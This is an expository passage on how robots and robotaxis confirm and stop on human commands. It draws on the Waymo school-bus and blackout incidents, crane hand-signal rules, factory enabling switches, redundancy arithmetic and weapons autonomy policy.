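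*Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be: assigning a probability to each place, painting likely areas on a map, and listing places from most to least likely. The researchers expected painting to be the easiest to use, but participants had a better experience with the ranked list than with either of the others. The list was also more efficient than assigning probabilities, and painting was the least accurate. The study did not measure which wrong interpretations people would approve. It suggests that a robot should ask "where should I look first?" rather than ask for percentages, and that designers should test a question on users before assuming it is easy to answer.

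### A wrong answer about a school bus

A robot's question can make things worse, as happened in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus after a remote assistant told it to proceed. The stopped car had asked the assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, another vehicle then drove past the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo passed while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports instead that passing vehicles prompted the car to ask. In either case, the assistant may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus had finished loading.

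The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering. The question also leaves out what the car will do next. People often say "no" to stop something, but here it let the car proceed. A question such as "May I pass this bus?" would have made "no" the safe answer.

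The confirmation rule assumes that the operator never overrules a correct interpretation. If the operator does so with probability *r*, and each such error causes a loss of *K*, asking adds *prK* to the expected loss. Suppose a car is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active. Waiting unnecessarily causes a loss of 10, while passing a bus that is loading children causes an expected loss of 10,000. Asking can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, but if the operator overrules 1% of correct stops, it adds 0.95 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 95. The car should stay where it is and keep watching the stop arm, which will retract by itself.

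The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, and relied on delayed images from the car's cameras. Seven companies that run automated vehicles answered questions about remote assistance from US Senator Edward Markey. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that network delays varied between companies, apparently because each decides for itself how much delay is safe. None of the companies disclosed how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

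According to Senator Markey's office, all seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. The doubt is fair, at least for that car. If a car asks because it can't tell whether a signal is active, it may also fail to recognize a dangerous answer, so the protection is weakest when the car needs to ask.

### The San Francisco blackout

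On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go, and that evening too many cars asked at once.

Waymo acknowledged the problem a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

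| Time on 20 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of its cars |

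By Waymo's account, requests for confirmation caused delays because some cars waited at dark intersections until an assistant answered. Waymo attributes most of the city's gridlock to the blackout itself, and it hasn't said how many cars waited for confirmation or for how long.

Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per car. Several reports, including Machine Herald's and a summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, give 1,500 or more as the number of stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number of long waits for confirmation. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

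Even a small share of stuck cars can do serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text telling Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

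The confirmation rule can work well for one car but fail for hundreds. On an ordinary day, asking about a dark traffic light takes a few seconds, a delay worth accepting to reduce the risk of a crash. But the rule assumes that each question arises independently, and a blackout gives many cars the same doubt at the same time. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Each car that asks also lengthens the wait for others, but its decision to ask doesn't account for that delay.

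Staffing limits how large a spike in requests the assistants can absorb. In a post, Waymo (2026) said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That is probably enough when cars rarely need help. Two weeks later, at a city hearing on the blackout, the company's representatives declined to give the ratio, according to SFCTA. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the software determined how often the cars asked for help,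 so adding staff is only one possible remedy.

The order in which the assistants answer requests also matters. In a post for Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, a legal scholar points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that is stuck behind another that is still waiting for an answer. It would be better to start with the cars at the front, or with any car blocking a fire engine.

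Waymo set up these checks as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was much smaller, and has since changed when its cars ask. The company can now mark a whole region as being without power, so that hundreds of cars there don't each have to ask about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in these requests now also alerts staff, who can respond before a backlog forms. At the hearing, the company described further changes, including a system for handling the most urgent problems first and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

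Cars that ask for confirmation less often will also act on more of their mistakes. A blackout is evidence that a dark traffic light has failed, but not that nobody is directing traffic. According to Waymo, police officers had to take over some of the intersections that evening. A car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal, so it still needs to check for an officer at every dark light and ask if it isn't sure.

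The car needs somewhere safe to wait when no answer comes. During the blackout, the cars waiting for confirmation stayed at the intersections. A car that can estimate the delay could pull over before the junction or take another route, and ask from there. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park, but by then some cars were already in the way.

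## Safeguards for commands that could cause serious harm

A robot asks for confirmation only if its software rates its reading of a command as uncertain. A lifting robot that misreads a greeting as "lower the load" with high confidence won't ask. Machines that can kill people therefore need protections that still work when the software is highly confident in a wrong reading. Crane crews and factory engineers already use many of these protections.

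### Hand signals on a building site

A crane driver often can't see where the load is going, so a signaller on the ground directs the lift. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates this work under 29 CFR 1926, subpart CC. Its rules call the driver the "operator", but "driver" is clearer here because that person receives the commands.

OSHA's *Signals—general requirements* (2012) and *Signal person qualifications* together cover all four questions a robot has to answer about a signal.

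| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A signaller who directs several cranes must identify which one each signal is for | Was this a command at all, for this crane? |
| The crew uses standard hand signals, or agrees on others beforehand | What did it ask for? |
| Signallers must pass a test before they give any signals | May this person give that command? |
| Only one person at a time may signal to a crane | May this person give that command? |
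| The driver must stop safely if something interrupts the signals | Does the command still hold? |
| The driver must obey a stop from anyone | For "stop", the driver doesn't need to ask who gave it |

The general signalling rules had the same wording in January 2025, according to a copy on FindLaw.

Crane signallers take a practical test and an oral or written one. They have to know the signals and understand how loads swing and stop, and how the boom bends as it lifts them. The employer keeps proof of each person's qualification at the site, including which types of signal they are qualified to give. A robot could use these records to check whether someone is authorized to give a command, but it would still have to match the person signalling to a name in the records.

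Some standard signals are safer to misread than others. In OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*, "stop" is one arm held out to the side, palm down, and swung back and forth. "Emergency stop" is the same movement with both arms, so a driver who sees only one arm still stops the crane. The underwater robot that mistook the two-handed "surfacing top" for "surfacing" did not have this protection. Misreading other crane signals can cause the wrong movement. A thumb pointing up means "raise boom", and a thumb pointing down means "lower boom". If the fingers also open and close while the thumb points up, the boom should rise while the load goes down. A single image taken while the fingers are closed would look like plain "raise boom". The moving fingers also help show how long the command applies, because the signaller keeps moving them for as long as the load should move.

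After an interruption, even once contact is restored, the driver can't continue until the signaller gives a proper signal again and the driver understands it. In the crash behind Waymo's 2026 recall, a robotaxi with this rule would have stayed put when traffic hid the officer. In a voice command, the signaller names the function and direction, then the distance or speed, and finishes with a stop command for that function.

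Under the US rule, the driver must obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it", and anyone who notices a safety problem must give that signal to the driver or the signaller. The Government of Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) require drivers of materials-handling machines to obey an emergency stop signal only from people the employer has let into the workplace. If a trespasser saw a load about to fall and signalled a stop, the US rule would require the driver to obey, but the Canadian rule, read strictly, would not. The US rule is easier for a robot to follow because the robot doesn't have to work out who is a trespasser.

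The rules contain no error rates, so they show what the industry settled on but not how well it works. They also rely on a person at the controls. A crane driver with a safety concern may refuse to handle a load until a qualified person has judged it safe, whatever the signaller wants. A robot that replaces the driver takes over that duty, and it may not notice a frayed sling or a worker walking under the hook.

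One provision allows an employer to introduce a new type of signal after demonstrating that it communicates at least as effectively as voice, sound or the standard hand signals, or that it meets a national standard with the same requirement. A designer could test a gesture-controlled robot in a similar way by having the robot and a trained driver interpret the same signals under the same conditions.

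### Why letting go and clenching both stop a robot

Factory robots usually work behind fences, but a person programming one may have to stand inside the fence, within reach of the arm. The international standard for these robots, ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers enabling functions, emergency stops, restarts and control from a single point. It refers to IEC 60947-5-8:2020 for three-position enabling switches and ISO 13850:2015 for emergency stops. The European version, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), sets a deadline of March 2027 for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

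DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers to an earlier edition, describes an enabling switch on the teach pendant that the programmer holds and can squeeze to three positions.

| Position | What the hand is doing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letting go | The robot can't move |
| 2 | Holding the switch halfway | The robot may move if the programmer also presses a motion key |
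| 3 | Clenching | The robot stops |

Position 3 exists because a person in an emergency may either drop an object or hold on tighter. Tests found both reactions, according to a note in the US robot standard that is reproduced in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* points out that older switches, which had only "on" and "off", protect only people who let go. When a clenched hand relaxes from position 3 to position 2, the switch must not permit motion again, or the arm could start moving just as the person begins to recover.

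Holding the enabling switch only allows a separate control to start the machine, and releasing it stops the machine and blocks a new start (IEC, 2020). The separate control doesn't have to be as reliable as the switch. DGUV warns that this control, the motion key, may use ordinary electronics. If the key has failed in the "on" state, squeezing the enabling switch can be enough to make the robot move, and DGUV wants employees to learn about this in training.

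A camera could imitate part of this design. The robot would move only while it saw the operator's hand held in an agreed pose, and would stop if the hand dropped, closed into a fist or was hidden from view. This is safer than relying on a "stop" gesture, which the robot would miss if the camera were blocked. However, a resting hand might resemble the agreed pose. DGUV also explains that the safety parts of a robot's controls must keep working after any single fault, which usually requires two channels that check each other. One camera with one classifier is unlikely to meet that requirement.

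### One control station and a separate restart

Someone inside the fence is in danger if a colleague at another panel can start the arm. Robots therefore have a mode selector, often a key switch. ANSI, the US standards body, describes the 2025 requirement as a selector that people can lock in each position, with only one mode of control allowed per position. The programmer can take the key inside the fence. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, from the Association for Advancing Automation, describes this single point of control as the programmer's primary safeguard. A robot that also accepted gestures would have to ignore all of them except "stop" while somebody was using the pendant.

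After a worker unlocks an emergency stop button, the robot has to stay still until somebody presses a start control, because ending a stop isn't a command to move. Similarly, under OSHA's *Conveyors* (2010), a conveyor belt on a US building site can't start again until somebody resets the switch that stopped it.

The robot chapter of OSHA's technical manual describes an accident that shows what can happen without this separation. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor with a cloth while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent a signal that let the robot resume its path, and the arm hit the worker. This was a false trigger, because nobody had meant to give the robot a command.

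Some robots that share space with people don't need a separate restart. They pause with the power on while a person is near, and OSHA's manual allows them to resume automatically once sensors confirm that everybody has left. This is reasonable where the sensors cover the whole space and can detect what caused the stop. It wouldn't suit a robot that stopped because a stranger raised a palm, since the robot may not be able to detect the stranger's reason.

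None of the clause headings in ISO 10218-1:2025 mentions gestures. The closest is "hand-guided control", in which a person physically leads the arm. General clauses, such as the one on means of controlling the robot, may still apply to gestures, but they are unlikely to give designers step-by-step instructions. The standard excludes underwater, military, airborne, medical and household robots, and service robots that the public can reach. Most of the gesture-controlled robots that researchers have tested fall into one of those groups.

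A gesture can't replace the emergency stop button either. The Robot Report lists hardwired emergency stops among the functions that both of the new edition's robot classes need. The wiring matters because, as DGUV explains, unplugging a pendant breaks the circuit and stops the whole system. Association for Advancing Automation's *News About Changes in Robot Standards* warns that the emergency stop on a wireless pendant doesn't work as one when it isn't connected. A "stop" gesture also lacks the protection of a wired circuit, because the robot carries on if the camera misses it. The gesture is still worth having for people who can't reach a button.

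### Extra steps before a dangerous command

Designers can add further barriers between a signal and a harmful action. Each covers a different failure.

| Safeguard | A failure it prevents | A failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, such as a key and then a command | One stray movement starts the machine | The operator performs both steps out of habit |
| Two people | One person makes a mistake, or is an impostor | Both rely on the same wrong information |
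| A second, independent channel | The camera misreads a hand | The operator wants the wrong thing and sends it twice |
| A preview of the motion | The robot understands the words but plans the wrong movement | Somebody walks into the path after the approval |
| A delay in which people can cancel | A false trigger that somebody notices | Nobody is watching |
| Limits on speed and force | A wrong movement causes a severe injury | A slow arm can still cut or crush |

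**Two-step commands** work best if the first step expires. Under the edition that DGUV describes, a programmer testing a robot at high speed must select that mode and then press another button. The permission lapses if the enabling switch goes unused for more than five minutes. An arming gesture can work the same way, with the permission expiring after a few seconds, but a key has the advantage that people don't turn it by accident during everyday movements such as scratching their head.

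**Two-person commands** already exist on building sites. If a crane driver stops a lift because of a safety problem, it can resume only when the driver and the signaller agree that they have solved the problem. In factories, DGUV suggests extra enabling switches when several people have to be inside the fence. The robot then moves only while everyone holds a switch in the middle position, so any one of them can stop it. This reduces working time somewhat. If three people each hold their switch correctly 99% of the time, the robot has permission to move about 97% of the time.

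**Previews** help with a mistake that OSHA's manual calls common, in which a worker tells the robot to move left and it moves to the worker's right. This can happen even when the robot recognises the command correctly, for example because the arm hangs from the ceiling and its left is the worker's right. An arrow on a screen or projected onto the floor would show the direction before the arm moved. The software that drives the motors has to generate this arrow, because a separate program that draws it from the recognised command may point it left while the arm goes right.

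**Delays** help only if people know the robot is about to act and can easily cancel. OSHA (2021) retains the rule that conveyors must sound a warning immediately before they start. If bystanders notice a robot's warning in time in 80% of false triggers, and the robot recognises 90% of their "stop" signs, it will cancel 72% of the false triggers and act on the other 28%. A cancel button within reach could raise the 90% figure. Delays are also a poor choice for urgent commands, such as lifting a beam off somebody's leg.

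**Limits** on speed and force can reduce the harm from wrong commands that get through. While a person programs a robot inside the fence, its speed normally stays at or below 250 millimetres a second. An arm at that speed travels 12.5 centimetres in half a second, compared with 50 centimetres at one metre a second. It also has only a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. The lower energy doesn't prevent crushing, because a slow motor can keep pushing after contact, so DGUV recommends an even lower speed where the robot could crush or shear something. Robots built to touch people also have force limits, but OSHA's manual advises preventing contact with the face and throat altogether. A robot holding a scalpel can still cut someone while staying within both limits.

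### Why two channels may be little better than one

Suppose a camera checks the scene once a second and falsely detects a start command in one check out of 1,000. That makes about 29 false triggers in an eight-hour shift (28,800 checks). A designer then adds a second channel with the same error rate and lets the robot start only if both agree. If the errors are independent, both channels are wrong at once in one check out of a million (0.001 × 0.001), or about once in 35 shifts.

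Two cameras that watch the same hand don't make independent errors, because a misleading pose can fool both. Let *p* be the error rate of each channel, and let *β* be the share of its errors that come from a cause affecting both. Then

P(both wrong) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes. The second covers separate errors that happen to coincide, and it is usually tiny.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Both channels wrong | False triggers in an eight-hour shift |
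|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 28.8 |

If just 10% of the errors have a shared cause, the second channel makes the robot about ten times safer instead of a thousand times. A third camera with the same weakness would hardly help, since it would fail under the same conditions as the first two. Replacing one camera with something that fails for different reasons, such as a foot pedal, would be more useful.

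A designer can't assume that *β*, the share of the first channel's errors that the second channel also makes, is small. To show with 95% confidence that *β* is below 1%, the designer would need to record about 300 errors by the first channel, with the second correct every time. If the first channel makes one error in 1,000 checks, that takes about 300,000 checks. Even this test doesn't cover the operator's own mistakes. A crane signaller who wrongly believes that the ground below is clear will give the "lower" command with both the hand sign and the button.

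Requiring two channels to agree before a robot starts also makes it miss more real commands. If each channel independently misses 5% of commands, the robot will miss 9.75%. For "stop", the designer can let either channel suffice. The robot then misses only 0.25% of stop commands, but it makes about twice as many false stops as it would with one channel.

### Weapons

Weapons are the extreme case because nobody can undo a shot and an enemy has good reason to imitate a command. US policy is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and replaced with a revised version in January 2023. Developers should check whether the 2023 version is still in force.

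The directive requires designers to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators didn't intend to target. The interface has to be easy for trained operators to understand, show what state the weapon is in, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Permission to use force also expires, as a traffic officer's wave does, because a weapon has to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

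The directive calls for an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. This allows weapons that select and attack targets after somebody has activated them. The directive also doesn't impose a two-person rule for every weapon, so a developer could meet its interface requirements and still build a weapon that one mistaken operator can fire.

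A hand signal is a poor way to order a robot to fire a weapon, since anyone watching can copy it. A soldier could use one to send a robot to a position, but firing should require at least a digitally signed message, and a second person's approval when there is time.

The rule that anyone may stop a machine is also hard to apply to weapons. If an armed robot stopped for every raised palm, an enemy could disable it by raising a hand. The robot could still accept a stop command from any soldier on its own side, including those not authorized to fire it, if the command came over a signed radio link. Even a genuine stop command could leave people undefended during an attack.

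### When stopping is dangerous

Crane and factory rules make stopping easy and starting hard. That works because a stopped crane is usually harmless. To see when the principle fails, suppose a robot detects a possible stop signal that has a probability *p* of being real. Let *F* be the loss from stopping needlessly and *M* the loss from ignoring a real stop. Stopping has the lower expected loss when

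p > F / (F + M)

If the harm of a needless stop (*F*) is 1 and the harm of missing a real signal (*M*) is 1,000, the robot should stop if there is even a 0.1% chance that the signal is real. If a needless stop could itself do serious harm, with *F* at 500, the threshold rises to 33%. This second case applies to a car on a railway crossing, where stopping whenever in doubt is a bad rule.

| Machine | What an immediate halt can do | A safer state |
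|---|---|---|
| Car on a railway crossing | Leaves it in front of a train | Stopped clear of the tracks |
| Arm holding a load | Drops the load, if the gripper or joints lose power | Brakes on and grip closed, or load on the ground |
| Air-powered clamp with a hand in it | Keeps the hand trapped | Pressure off and jaws open |
| Drone in flight | Makes it fall, if the motors stop | Hovering, then landed |

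The clamp comes from a real design problem, which an engineer describes in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Examining Robot Safety Standards*. When the machine's valves stop and hold position, a pinched person stays pinched. Releasing the air frees the person, but the cylinders slam when the air returns. The engineer had tried gentler valves and different programming, but neither fixed the slamming very well.

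The usual reply is that each system needs a defined *safe state*, and that "stop" should mean "go to the safe state". OPC Foundation, an industry group that standardises how machines exchange data, defines this as a state of the robot that is free of hazards. The crane rule already allows for it by telling drivers to stop *safely*. Factory standards do too, by distinguishing three kinds of stop:

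- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to brake, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brakes and leaves the power on.

For an arm with a heavy load, Category 0 is safe only if the brakes and gripper hold without power. Category 2 keeps the motors available to hold the load, but DGUV accepts it as a safety function only with additional measures, such as monitoring that the robot stays still. Category 1 puts less strain on the machine than Category 0, but depends on the drive electronics working when somebody presses the button. If the electronics fail, the arm could speed up, so a separate timer has to cut the power whether or not they work.

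A safe state doesn't remove the need for judgment. The car has to detect that it is on the tracks, and if a person is standing in front of it and a truck is behind, it may have no safe state to reach. Designers can at least base the choice on simple facts, such as a position on a map or the weight in a gripper, instead of on an AI model's interpretation of the scene. Often no available state will be completely free of hazards. A stopped robotaxi, for example, can block a fire engine. A robot that halts for anybody also gives strangers a way to disable it, as Steinberg and Gal showed in simulation with false safety alerts. For most machines, halting for anybody is worth that risk, but the robot should report repeated stops to its operator.

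Safeguards can also make a robot too hard to start. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, requiring two people to turn keys before it moves again could delay the rescue by minutes. ISO 10218-1:2025 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which lets designers provide for rescues without weakening the restart rule. Rescuers can push the arm away by hand while its motors stay off, so nobody has to give the robot a command.
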